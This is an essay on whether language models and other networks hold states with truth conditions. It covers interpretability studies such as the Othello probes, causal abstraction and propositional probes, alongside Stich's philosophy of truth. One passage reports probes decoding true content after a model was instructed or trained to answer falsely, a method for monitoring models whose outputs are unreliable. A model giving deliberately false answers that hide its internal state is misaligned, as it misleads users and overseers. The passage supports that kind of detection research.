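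Li and colleagues looked for the grid with probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer, which can detect more complicated patterns, had an error rate of 1.7% in the seventh layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2% on the seventh layer of a network with random weights, so the probe's accuracy on the trained network came mostly from what that network had learned.

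To change a square in the network's representation of the board, the researchers adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, say from white to black. They had to repeat this over several layers because later layers would otherwise partly restore the original board from unaltered activations. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. This second result is more impressive because the network cannot have learned from its training games how to continue from an impossible position.

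Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that they had been probing for the wrong property. The network classifies discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The direction for "mine" picks out black discs on black's turns and white discs on white's turns, so no single direction corresponds to *black*. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with at most 75% with the old labels. In the terms used earlier, part of the network's code went unread until researchers made a better guess about its content.

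The new labels also made intervention much simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues just added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations x in each layer:

x′ = x + α · p

Here p is the probe's direction and α sets the size of the push. The push left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without it. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. The rest of the network therefore responded correctly to the same directions that the probe used to read the board.

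*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the two-step account that emerged from this research, in which the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that from about the middle of the game, the network often works out the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it takes shortcuts when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing the board representation still changed the network's late-game predictions as expected, so it seems to use the board and the shortcuts together.

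*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later reported that seven different language models also learn the layout of the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on one game could alter the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probes. When the second game was Othello with the names of the squares scrambled, the two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, but a single rotation of the activation space aligned them almost perfectly (a similarity of 0.98, against 0.68 for random directions). The representation therefore seems to depend on the structure of the game and not on the squares' names.

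The limit comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained networks further on small invented datasets where the right answer depended only on the board. They then checked which positions the networks treated alike. The networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the boards themselves. Vafa and colleagues argue that if several descriptions of a situation can be decoded from a network, an ordinary probe cannot show which one the network uses. Their result is compatible with the interventions, because a network could compute the board on the way to the legal moves and still rely mostly on the moves when it learns something new. But it suggests that the board representation serves a narrow purpose. A person who knows what is on the board can use that knowledge for almost anything, and Stich requires this kind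 of inferential integration for a state to count as a belief.

### What passing the tests justifies

Yetman argues that results like these justify saying that language models have representations in the sense in which cognitive scientists attribute them to people and animals. In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation between input and output, and in that sense the claim would be trivial. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state R of a system to represent a feature z:

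- R carries information about z.
- The system is able to exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
- R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

When someone navigates by a map of Toronto, the map meets all four conditions for representing the city's streets. It also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the inks, because the navigator doesn't use that information. Probes test the first two conditions and interventions test the last two, and the Othello network meets all four.

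The argument also relies on ruling out the possibility that language models are enormous look-up tables, which store inputs with matching outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. The Othello network trained on no games with a C5 opening handled such games almost perfectly, so it was not looking them up. Yetman sees no other serious alternative to explaining the network's performance by representations.

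I think the second argument is weaker than the first, and one of Yetman's own examples shows why.

Maha collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or taken every right turn until she arrived. The last of these rules is neither a look-up table nor a map. Yetman replies that such rules break down when circumstances change, but concedes that whether a behaviour counts as robust depends on the range of circumstances considered. Vafa and colleagues found that a network could predict the orbits of planets very accurately, but when they trained it to predict forces, it produced a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of data. Networks may often work by a patchwork of such rules, so the case for representations has to rest mainly on the internal tests.

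Yetman also leaves out Harding's third condition, the possibility of misrepresentation. The accuracy of a representation doesn't determine whether its user succeeds. Someone who reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do fine by staying on them. That is a good reason not to use error as the test for whether a state is a representation at all, but a theory of truth conditions still needs the condition because it has to allow for error. Yetman takes no position on what fixes a representation's content, or on whether language models represent the world or only features of text. The tests can support a hypothesis about what a state means, but the researcher has to supply it.

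### Causal tracing, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

*Causal tracing* is a way to find the states that matter to a particular answer. Suppose a language model completes "Big Ben is in the city of" with "London". A researcher records all its activations, then runs it again with random noise added to the words "Big Ben", so that "London" becomes unlikely. The researcher repeats the noisy run many times, restoring one recorded state each time, and measures how much the probability of "London" recovers. If restoring a state brings the answer back, that state carries information the model uses to produce it. Causal tracing therefore mainly tests whether a state is used. It shows where the relevant information is, but doesn't settle whether the state stands for Big Ben, London, or something else that leads to the same answer.

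A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require the researcher to choose a property or an answer in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so most of the f's are zero for any given text. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. This tests what information the feature carries, though more loosely than a probe with labelled data does.

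Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by holding the feature at an artificial value and watching the output. Yetman describes how Adly Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. When they turned up a feature for brain sciences, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science. Yetman thinks these features appear to meet all four conditions. However, the evidence for use is less clear than in the Othello experiments, because a feature may affect the model differently at such an extreme value than at ordinary ones.

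*Attribution graphs* show how features contribute to one another and to a model's output. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced them, replaces parts of a language model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. For a given prompt, the researchers then trace which features of this "replacement model" contribute to which others, and draw the result as a graph. An attribution graph is relevant to both conditions, since its labels describe what the features respond to and its connections show what they affect. But the connections belong to the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so researchers still have to intervene on the original model to confirm them.

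### Swapping one state for another

The methods so far give a meaning to one state at a time. Geiger and colleagues wanted to test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. They describe the algorithm as a *causal model*, a small set of variables with rules for computing some from others. The causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if each variable corresponds to a part of the network, and changing the variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing that part affects the network's output.

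Their example is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might first compute a + b, store the result in some state L, and then add c. To test this, they use an *interchange intervention*, which takes the state that the network produces on one input and puts it in the same place during a run on another:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record L. If the hypothesis is right, L stores 4 + 5 = 9.
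2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). Normally the answer is 6.
3. During this second run, replace L with the recorded state.
4. The network should now compute 9 + 3 and answer 12.

If the answer is still 6, the network does not use L, however well a probe can read a + b from it. If it is 15, L apparently stores the complete sum. An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis, but it would also result if L stored a + c (4 + 6, plus 2 from the second run) or b + c (5 + 6, plus 1). Taking the state from a run on (4, 6, 9) instead separates all the possibilities:

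| What L stores | Answer with L from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with L from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. Using numbers from 0 to 9 gives 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs.

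Real networks rarely pass every time, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output) ÷ (all swaps tried)

A network can give the right answer for every ordinary input without working entirely as the causal model describes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with four possible inputs, each a pair of true-or-false values. The network is right on all four. The causal model has two intermediate variables, which allows 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 swaps. The network gives the wrong output after six of them, so its accuracy on these swaps is 26/32, or 81.25%.

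Of these methods, interchange interventions come closest to testing information and use together. A state counts as storing a + b only if it varies with a + b in the right way and the rest of the network uses it as a + b. A correlation between L and c doesn't matter unless it affects the output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the method also allows for states that misrepresent. Suppose a state normally tracks whether two faces have the same expression, and the network gives a wrong answer because the state registers two different expressions as the same. It is natural to say that the state misrepresents the faces, and this helps to explain the wrong answer.

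The stored sum may be spread across units that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) rotates the activation space so that researchers can swap the values along chosen directions without changing those at right angles to them. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that almost any algorithm will pass this swap test if researchers may use mappings of any complexity.

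Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a language task, judging how two sentences are logically related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" contradict each other. A version of BERT got 88% of the hardest test right, and an older kind of network got 46%. Swapping states showed that BERT partly followed an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results, while the older network showed no sign of it. Such partial matches are common, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses them by combining several causal models instead of requiring one to fit everywhere.

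### From concepts to propositions

The Othello directions have something like truth conditions, since *C4 holds one of my discs* is true or false. But the network needs only 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Texts can express far too many propositions for a language model to have a separate direction for each, so the model would have to build propositions out of parts, as Tarski's clauses build the truth conditions of thoughts. Researchers had begun to probe for whole propositions by 2021, when *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* tried to decode statements about the contents of beakers and the state of rooms in a text game.

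Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, assemble propositions from their parts. In the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", ordinary probes can detect all four names, but not who lives where. Earlier work suggested that the activation for each name is the sum of two components, one for the word itself and one that marks which name it is paired with. The second component is similar for "Alice" and "Laos" and different for "Alice" and "Peru".

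To find these markers, Feng and colleagues first removed the difference between them, so that the model matched countries to people only at chance level. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a person's activation and one to a country's, would restore the right answers. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. When they swapped only this part of the activations between two people, the model swapped their countries in its answers. A *propositional probe* uses simpler probes to find the people, countries, foods and occupations in a text, then uses these fifty dimensions to attach each country, food or occupation to the person whose marker matches it best.

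They trained the probe on simple template sentences about two people and tested it on the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu 2. The probe recovered all six propositions exactly in 97% of passages written from templates, 55% of passages rewritten as short stories, and 26% of Spanish translations. Most failures were partial. The average overlap between the probe's list and the correct one (the number of propositions on both lists divided by the number on either) was 90% for the stories and 78% for the Spanish. Asking the model direct questions worked better, with exact matches in 100%, 93% and 40% of passages.

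The probe did much better than direct questions when the model's answers were unreliable. After Feng and colleagues added the instruction "Always answer the opposite" to the template passages, direct questions recovered all six propositions only 7% of the time, compared with 98% for the probe. After they trained the model to answer wrongly about Spanish texts, direct questions recovered nothing, while the probe's average overlap was still 68%. The decoded propositions mostly stayed the same when the model's answers changed, so the probe must have been decoding something other than what the model was about to say.

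This is a small step from concepts to propositions. The probe covers only three relations (living in a place, liking a food and having an occupation), and it infers the relation from the type of word rather than decoding it. It also cannot record negation. Given "Carol has never lived in Italy", it would presumably still attach Italy to Carol, which is a version of Chalmers's problem of telling *Kill humans* from *Don't kill humans*. The evidence for use is also uneven. The swaps show that the model uses the markers, but Feng and colleagues tested the probes for countries, foods and occupations mainly to see whether the information was present, rather than whether the model used it.

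Changing situations are harder still to decode. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on texts in which objects move between boxes. The final token's activations did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes, whereas the equivalent activations in the Othello network encode the whole board. The probes' failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since it may be spread over several tokens. But it means that researchers cannot assume a language model encodes a whole situation in a single token's activations.

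None of this yet shows that a model has an attitude, such as belief, toward what it represents. The propositional probe decodes the content of a passage, and a model might represent that Alice lives in Laos while treating the passage as fiction. To find beliefs, some researchers have trained probes to separate statements that a model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. Yetman reports that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried this on a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. Their probes worked well on six sets of statements but did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases worse than chance. The probes had apparently found a feature that only correlated with truth in the original examples. In *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann nonetheless reject general arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and treat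 the question as largely empirical.

They later proposed conditions that a state should meet to count as a belief. As Yetman summarises them, the state should be accurate, coherent with the model's other beliefs, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it as a belief when generating text. The last condition is the hardest to test, because a supposition and a belief can have the same content and differ only in how the model uses them. Goals would need different tests, because these four conditions cover only states that are supposed to fit the world, and a probe that compares a state with the facts cannot identify a state whose role is to change them.

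## Stich's view: most possible belief-like states get no truth conditions

Nanda and colleagues could label the Othello network's directions "mine", "yours" and "empty" because the states had contents that people can put into words. Stich argues that many possible minds have states for which no label would be right, since nothing would make those states true or false. He made the case in section 5.4 of *The Fragmentation of Reason* and restated it in his 1991 reply to four critics. Stich's argument has five steps:

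1. A belief-like state is true or false only if it has a truth condition.
2. It has a truth condition only if our intuitive interpretation function assigns it one.
3. That function is causal-functional. It assigns a truth condition to a complex state only if (a) the state's elements have the right sort of causal connections to the world, and (b) the constructions that join the elements are close relatives of the ones we use.
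4. Many possible systems of mental storage fail (a) or (b).
5. So many possible belief-like states are neither true nor false.

Stich writes "many" in the fourth step and gives no proportion, though he also says that truth applies "only in a very limited domain". To justify "most", he would need a way of counting possible minds. There are infinitely many of them, and the share of an infinite collection that has some property can depend on the order in which you count. If you list the whole numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, even numbers make up a third of the list instead of half, as they do in the usual order.

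Still, it is easy to see why the share might be small. One unconnected element is enough to deprive a whole state of its truth condition. Suppose that a fraction e of a mind's elements have the right connections, that a fraction c of its constructions resemble ours, and that the two are independent. A state with k elements then has a truth condition with probability

c × eᵏ

If e and c are both one half, the result is 1/16 for a state with three elements and 1/128 for one with six. If both are 1, every state has a truth condition, regardless of length. The formula is only an illustration, and applying it to a particular kind of mind requires values for e and c.

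The second premise is the most open to challenge. Field hoped that researchers would discover what denotation is, as chemists discovered what valence is. If they did, a state could have a content even if we had no intuitions about it, just as an element had a valence before any chemist knew what it was. Stich expects no such discovery. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he argues that a philosophical theory of reference is a piece of descriptive psychology, which tries to spell out the unspoken theory behind people's judgements. In his example, a man in biblical times survived three days inside a great fish, but the story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about somebody else. On Russell's theory "Jonah" denotes the survivor, and on the causal theory it denotes the man the tall tales were about. Philosophers count this case in favour of the causal theory because they intuitively take "Jonah" to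 denote the second man, and Stich sees nothing else that could make the theory correct.

He also thinks that we lack clear intuitions about unfamiliar cases. "Where nature doesn't itch, folk theory often doesn't scratch," he writes. To test this, he suggests choosing a central term from a theory you accept, imagining that the theory's claims have to be replaced one after another, and asking at each step whether the old term referred to anything. Stich reports that most people who try this often have no clear intuition once the theory is badly wrong. He admits that he lacks the data for a really persuasive defence. The test also concerns words in discredited human theories, so it supports his claim about strange minds only indirectly. But if people can't say whether a failed theory's terms referred to anything, they will probably find it no easier to say what the states of an utterly unfamiliar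 mind refer to.

### A mind with three states

Imagine an animal that stores three belief-like states, all of them useful to it.

The state BERRIES POISONOUS stops the animal from eating certain berries. Those berries cause the BERRIES part of the state, the animal acquired the POISONOUS part through earlier illnesses, and the whole state applies a property to a kind of thing. Our interpretation function gives the state the truth condition that those berries are poisonous.

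GLIM NEAR makes the animal go home by a different path. Damp, hunger and the calls of owls all activate GLIM, in proportions that change every few days, so GLIM has never had a stable connection to any one thing. The state is useful because predators cannot learn the animal's route, but it fails condition (a).

The last state is a blend of 60% BERRIES, 30% WATER and 10% NIGHT. Each element has ordinary causes. The proportions affect how quickly the animal switches from one task to another, and when two blends merge, the result depends on which came first. Nothing in this role resembles "and", "or", "if … then" or the application of a property to an object, so we can't use Tarski's clauses to derive a truth condition from the three references, and the blend fails condition (b).

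| State s | Right causal connections? | Construction like ours? | I(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERRIES POISONOUS | yes | yes | those berries are poisonous |
| GLIM NEAR | no | yes | undefined |
| 60% BERRIES, 30% WATER, 10% NIGHT | yes | no | undefined |

The table follows the causal theory that Stich attributes to common sense, and other theories would give different entries. Success semantics might give GLIM NEAR the truth condition that the other path is safe, because the animal would then be guaranteed to get home. The third row depends on how close a "close relative" has to be, and Stich offers no test. Field's version of Tarski's definition has no clauses for "most" and "necessarily", but logicians have written them. Perhaps they could also write a clause for blends, in which case the state would have truth conditions that nobody had yet worked out.

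Condition (b) depends on how states interact, not on what they look like. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, argues that a brain state has syntactic structure only if its causal interactions with other states match formal relations among sentences, so an anatomist could not see its syntax by examining it in isolation. The same should hold for networks. Feng and colleagues found that a language model marks "Alice" and "Laos" as a pair by adding similar components to their activations. This looks nothing like an English sentence, but it may still count as an ordinary construction if the rest of the model treats the pair as a person and her country.

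### TRUTH* and the other rivals of truth

Another of Stich's arguments applies even to states that our interpretation function covers. He calls that function idiosyncratic because it is one of a huge number of possible functions and, he thinks, only custom favours it. Stich uses a different function, which maps WATER to *H₂O or XYZ*, to define a property he calls TRUTH*. His belief that Thales drank water is TRUE* if and only if Thales drank either H₂O or XYZ. The two functions interpret the same brain state differently. Loewer's example is a function that swaps cats and dogs, so that "The cat is on the mat" is true* if and only if the dog is on the mat. There are endlessly many such functions, and each defines its own alternative to truth.

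Stich argues that the causal chains our function follows have little in common. The chain connecting the name "Rebecca" to his daughter is very different from the one connecting "water" to water, and both differ from the one connecting "quark" to quarks. As far as he can see, they share only the fact that common sense accepts them as fixing reference. This is his answer to the objection that our function follows real causal chains while the others are inventions.

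*Caring About the Truth* (Miščević 1991) quotes a passage in which Stich calls our function from belief-like states to truth conditions "both partial and idiosyncratic". A partial function gives no value for some states, while an idiosyncratic one gives values that could just as well have been different. A function can have one property without the other. The square root function is partial on the real numbers, since it gives no real value for negative numbers, but nobody thinks it is arbitrary. A function that assigned a truth condition to every possible state could still be an arbitrary choice.

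The charges are also in tension, because if many functions are as good as ours, some of them will cover the states that ours leaves out. A footnote in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010) describes a function that covers every belief. It gives the content *1 + 1 = 2* to every belief in an arbitrary collection and *1 + 1 = 3* to all the others, though it is useless for explaining what anyone does. So when Stich concludes that GLIM NEAR has no truth condition, he can only mean that it has none under our function. That is enough to support his claim that truth matters less than people think. To determine whether GLIM NEAR has a content at all, one would first have to say what makes one interpretation function better than another, and Stich doubts that there is a good answer.

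### The Genie's offers

Experiments by Richard Nisbett, Lee Ross, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others seemed to show that bright people often reason badly, which led Stich to ask what would count as an improvement. He imagines a Genie who offers to change how we form and update our beliefs so that we end up with more justified beliefs, or with more true ones. The Genie could equally offer us more TRUE* beliefs. Stich claims that once people see how many rivals truth has, most of them will not find the offer of more true beliefs especially tempting, because they will not value true beliefs for their own sake and will have no reason to think truth more useful than all its rivals.

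To show that truth can be worse for a believer than a rival property, Stich describes Harry, whose plane is going to crash. Harry will catch the plane and die if he has a true belief about when it leaves, but he will miss it and live if he believes it leaves an hour later than it does. The rival property agrees with truth on everything except the departure time, where it swaps the two hours, and Harry would be better off with beliefs that have that property.

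Stich calls it conservative to value true beliefs for their own sake, for two reasons. First, our function is partial, so some minds have no states that could be true. The Genie might offer us such a mind, with states like GLIM NEAR that would make us far better at getting through life. A person who cared only about true beliefs would have to turn it down. Second, our function is idiosyncratic, so valuing truth means adopting a goal we inherited from a tradition we never examined.

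The first reason applies only to someone who values nothing but true beliefs. Someone who also values health can accept the Genie's offer with some regret. In a 1994 review of Stich's book, Miriam Solomon also noted that he allows scientists to aim to discover important truths, which fits badly with his view that truth is not worth pursuing.

### Immanent truth, desires and driving on the right

Stich's four critics in the 1991 symposium were Jonathan Cohen, Alvin Goldman, Gilbert Harman and William Lycan.

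Harman distinguishes a *transcendent* notion of truth, which applies to anyone's thoughts by way of an interpretation function, from an *immanent* notion, which applies only to thoughts in one's own language of thought. On the immanent notion, my thought that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. Harman argued that Stich's case fails for immanent truth. Stich replied that immanent truth covers even less, since it does not apply to beliefs that use concepts one lacks. If the Genie offered the schoolboy who lacks the concept of valence the concepts and beliefs of leading scientists, and the boy valued only immanent truth, he would have to refuse, because none of the new beliefs could be true by his present notion. Stich calls people who value transcendent truth epistemic conservatives and people who value immanent truth epistemic reactionaries.

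The reply works only if the boy wants truth as his present concepts define it. Few people who want to know the truth about chemistry mean only the chemistry they already understand. The boy could want his future thoughts to be true by the standard he will have when he thinks them, in which case he should accept the offer. But this helps only those who can acquire the new concepts. A researcher who studies the animal and can never think with GLIM gets no truth condition from the immanent notion.

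Harman and Goldman also suggested that Stich's argument proves too much, because a similar argument would show that we shouldn't care whether our desires come true. Stich replied that the Genie changes only minds, not the world, and that hardly anyone would be tempted by an offer to change their desires so that the world satisfied more of them. He compares this to Stoicism. His reply explains why the two offers feel different, but the difficulty remains. Stich wants to judge ways of reasoning by whether they bring about what we value, and the rule that assigns satisfaction conditions to desires seems as idiosyncratic as the one that assigns truth conditions to beliefs. If a mind's goals had no satisfaction conditions, it would be meaningless to ask whether it got what it wanted, and we would have to judge its success by something else, such as its health or survival.

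Another of Goldman's objections concerned standards of justification. He took Stich to rely on differences between cultures, and suggested that we could add other cultures' standards to our own. Stich replied that his point does not depend on whether any culture uses the alternative standards. He says he could learn to rate beliefs by their agreement with a venerated text without caring how they scored.

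Lycan agreed with much of Stich's case but compared truth to driving on the right. Everyone needs to choose the same side, whichever it is, and switching takes a lot of work. Stich doubted that we use the notion of truth much in communication. He added that a country has only two sides of the road to choose from, whereas we could move away from truth in small steps. Lycan also thought that natural selection could hardly have done better than to give us methods that tend to produce true beliefs. Stich found it hard to see how selection could have hit on such an odd relation so precisely, and conceded that neither of them had much evidence.

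Cohen objected that there is only one world to know. Stich suspected that the objection had some merit, but said he did not know what his view implied about metaphysics. Solomon added that even if there are several acceptable notions of truth, that doesn't mean we should stop caring about truth. We need only give up the idea that exactly one set of sentences is correct. She also pointed out that Stich had shown only that occasional true sentences could count as false* on another scheme, not that true and false sentences could change places wholesale.

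### Caring whether it is raining

Deflationists reject the view of truth behind the idiosyncrasy argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*, they hold that calling "snow is white" true is, in a strong sense, equivalent to saying that snow is white, and that truth has no underlying nature. If they are right, wanting a true belief about the weather is just wanting to know whether it is raining, and does not involve wanting one's brain to stand in some complicated causal relation to the rain.

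Miščević defends this last idea without calling it deflationism. He cares whether his belief that Mary loves him is true only because he cares whether Mary loves him. He also compares interpretation functions to languages. A biologist who speaks only English tries to say things that are true in English, but nobody would accuse her of caring about truth-in-English at the expense of truth-in-Croatian. If a physicist were told that her equations were mostly false as physics but would be true if they were about nineteenth-century German opera, she would be unmoved, because she wanted to know about physics.

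*Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition* also argues that the various TRUTH predicates do not compete, because they all stand for the same goal, believing "p" only if p. This seems a good answer to the charge of idiosyncrasy. A person who wants to know where Mary is has already settled what her question is about, so learning that other functions exist gives her no reason to change it.

Deflationism doesn't close the gaps in coverage. The deflationist's pattern is "'p' is true if and only if p", which we use by putting the same sentence in both blanks. For GLIM NEAR, we have nothing to write in the second blank. A deflationist could say that the question of its truth doesn't arise for us, or that it would arise only for a creature able to think with GLIM, but neither answer gives a researcher a truth condition.

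### What a true belief is worth

Loewer uses decision theory to defend the value of truth as a means to other things. In a story version of his main example, a prize is behind one of two doors, and you may open one. There is a 60% chance that the prize is behind the left door, where it is worth 10 to you, and a 40% chance that it is behind the right door, where it is worth 8.

- If you know nothing more, you should open the left door, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The right door is worth only 0.4 × 8 = 3.2.
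- If you first get a true belief about where the prize is, you always open the right one of the two, and the average is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 8) = 9.2. The information is worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2.
- If you first get a true* belief, where true* swaps left and right, you always open the wrong door and get 0. You are 6 worse off than if you had not looked.

Loewer shows that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, seeking the truth about such a question is always worth at least as much as a comparable policy of seeking truth*. The information is worth at most 3.2, so looking for it is not always worthwhile. He also has to assume that you forget which policy you chose, because anyone who knew that a policy produced false beliefs would stop holding them. This is one reason he finds it hard to take seriously the idea of choosing to pursue something other than truth.

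He treats Harry's flight the same way. In his version, the plane is equally likely to leave at eight or at nine, and the eight o'clock plane has a 2% chance of crashing. Leaving home at seven is worth 10 to Harry, or 0 if his plane crashes. Leaving home at eight is worth 11 if his plane leaves at nine and 8 if it has already left.

| Policy | Plane leaves at eight | Plane leaves at nine | Average |
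|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at seven without checking | 9.8 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Act on the true time | 9.8 | 11 | 10.4 |
| Act on the swapped time | 8 | 10 | 9.0 |

(Loewer prints 8.9 for the last policy, but his figures give 9.0.) Checking the time is the best policy, even though it occasionally leads to someone's death. Harry was unlucky, like a gambler who bets that the next card will not be an ace and then sees an ace. These averages use Harry's own probabilities. If a crash were likely and he didn't know it, learning the true time could leave him worse off on average. Here Loewer relies on our experience that people who consult accurate timetables catch more trains.

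Loewer's argument depends on changing how beliefs arise while keeping their effects fixed. In the third case of the doors, you get the state LEFT when the prize is on the right, and LEFT still makes you open the left door. If LEFT made you open the right door instead, the calculation would give 9.2 again. On most causal-functional theories, LEFT would then mean *right*, and your belief would be true. So the calculation measures how well a state's causes fit its effects, which the information and use conditions together also test for.

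*True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* grants that true beliefs often help us but denies that their truth is what helps. Blue hammers may be better than yellow ones because the blue brand happens to be sturdy, and then the colour itself drives no nails. Call a belief "helpful" if acting on it would in fact achieve its goal. Your belief that aspirin will cure your headache may be true and still not be helpful, if a prankster has filled the aspirin bottle with sugar pills. Once we know that a belief is helpful, learning that it is also true changes nothing:

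P(success | helpful and true) = P(success | helpful) = 1

The paper concludes that truth plays no causal part in success. But the definition of "helpful" already includes success. The same method could show that sturdiness doesn't help a hammer, since all that matters is being a hammer that would drive the nail. The paper answers this kind of objection by claiming that truth is just as artificial a property as helpfulness, which relies on Stich's claim that the causal chains that fix reference have nothing in common.

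### Can a state be useful without a truth condition?

Loewer's calculations compare true beliefs with false ones. In a footnote he says it is not obvious that there can be belief-like states with no truth conditions, but he supposes for argument's sake that there are and does not discuss them further. His formulas cannot be applied to such a state, because they depend on which door a state represents the prize as being behind.

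We can extend the calculation by considering only which door the state makes you open. Suppose your choice is statistically independent of where the prize is, and you open the left door with probability q. Your average is then 6q + 3.2(1 − q), which is never more than 6. You can average more than 6 only if your internal states, taken together, carry some information about where the prize is.

No single state has to carry the prize's location, however. Suppose a network has two units, each either on or off. The first is on or off at random. The second copies the first when the prize is on the right and does the opposite when it is on the left. Later processing opens the left door whenever the units differ. The network always finds the prize and scores 9.2, yet each unit is on half the time wherever the prize is. A probe on either unit would find nothing, and so would a linear probe on both.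 An interpreter who gave contents only to single units would leave both uninterpreted, even though the prize's location can be read off the pair.

The limit of 6 also assumes that the prize stays put whatever you tend to do. But predators learn an animal's habits, so being unpredictable can be an advantage in itself. This is why GLIM NEAR can help the animal without tracking anything in particular. So Stich is right that states without truth conditions can be useful. But for any task where success depends on fixed facts about the world, a mind that does well must carry information about those facts somewhere, and an interpreter can start by looking for it.

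### From possible minds to trained networks

Even if very few possible states have truth conditions, most of the states in a particular network might have them. Suppose there were only a million possible belief-like states and a thousand of them, or 0.1%, had truth conditions. A network with 500 states might have 450 from that thousand, or none. We could expect about 0.1% of the network's states to have truth conditions only if training selected states without regard to whether they had them.

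Training on human text probably does not select them that way. The people who wrote the text were mostly thinking about things they had causal connections to, and they combined their thoughts in ordinary human ways. States that track the same things help predict what such people write, and the probes for board squares and for people's countries found states of this kind. But training rewards the predictions, not how the network reaches them, so it will tend to keep a shifting mixture like GLIM if that makes the predictions slightly better. There is no reason to think that e and c in the formula c × eᵏ are the same for a language model as for possible minds in general, and researchers would have to measure the model's coverage directly.

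The result would also depend on whether condition (a) allows connections that run entirely through other people's words, as a text-only model's do. If it does, many of the model's states may have truth conditions. If not, none of its states about the physical world do, however closely they match the world and however well the model uses them.

### States without truth conditions and beliefs without separate states

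Stich also helped develop the argument about the sixteen-sentence network, which raises a different problem from limited coverage. Ramsey and colleagues argued that common sense is committed to *propositional modularity*, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete states, that they have contents, and that they cause other beliefs and actions. Their network stores the information that dogs have fur, and it is clear what would make that true, but the network has no separate state for that piece of information. The imaginary animal does have three separate states, but two of them have no truth conditions.

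The philosopher Andy Clark tried to show that individual beliefs can cause actions in a network even if it stores its beliefs thoroughly mixed together. As Stich describes Clark's proposal, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur.

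Stich objects that people often have more than one sufficient reason for a conclusion. If Inspector Clouseau had lacked the belief about the train that led him to suspect the butler, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part. Researchers can test for this kind of redundancy in a network only if they can remove one belief without disturbing the others, and the shared weights in the sixteen-sentence network make this difficult.

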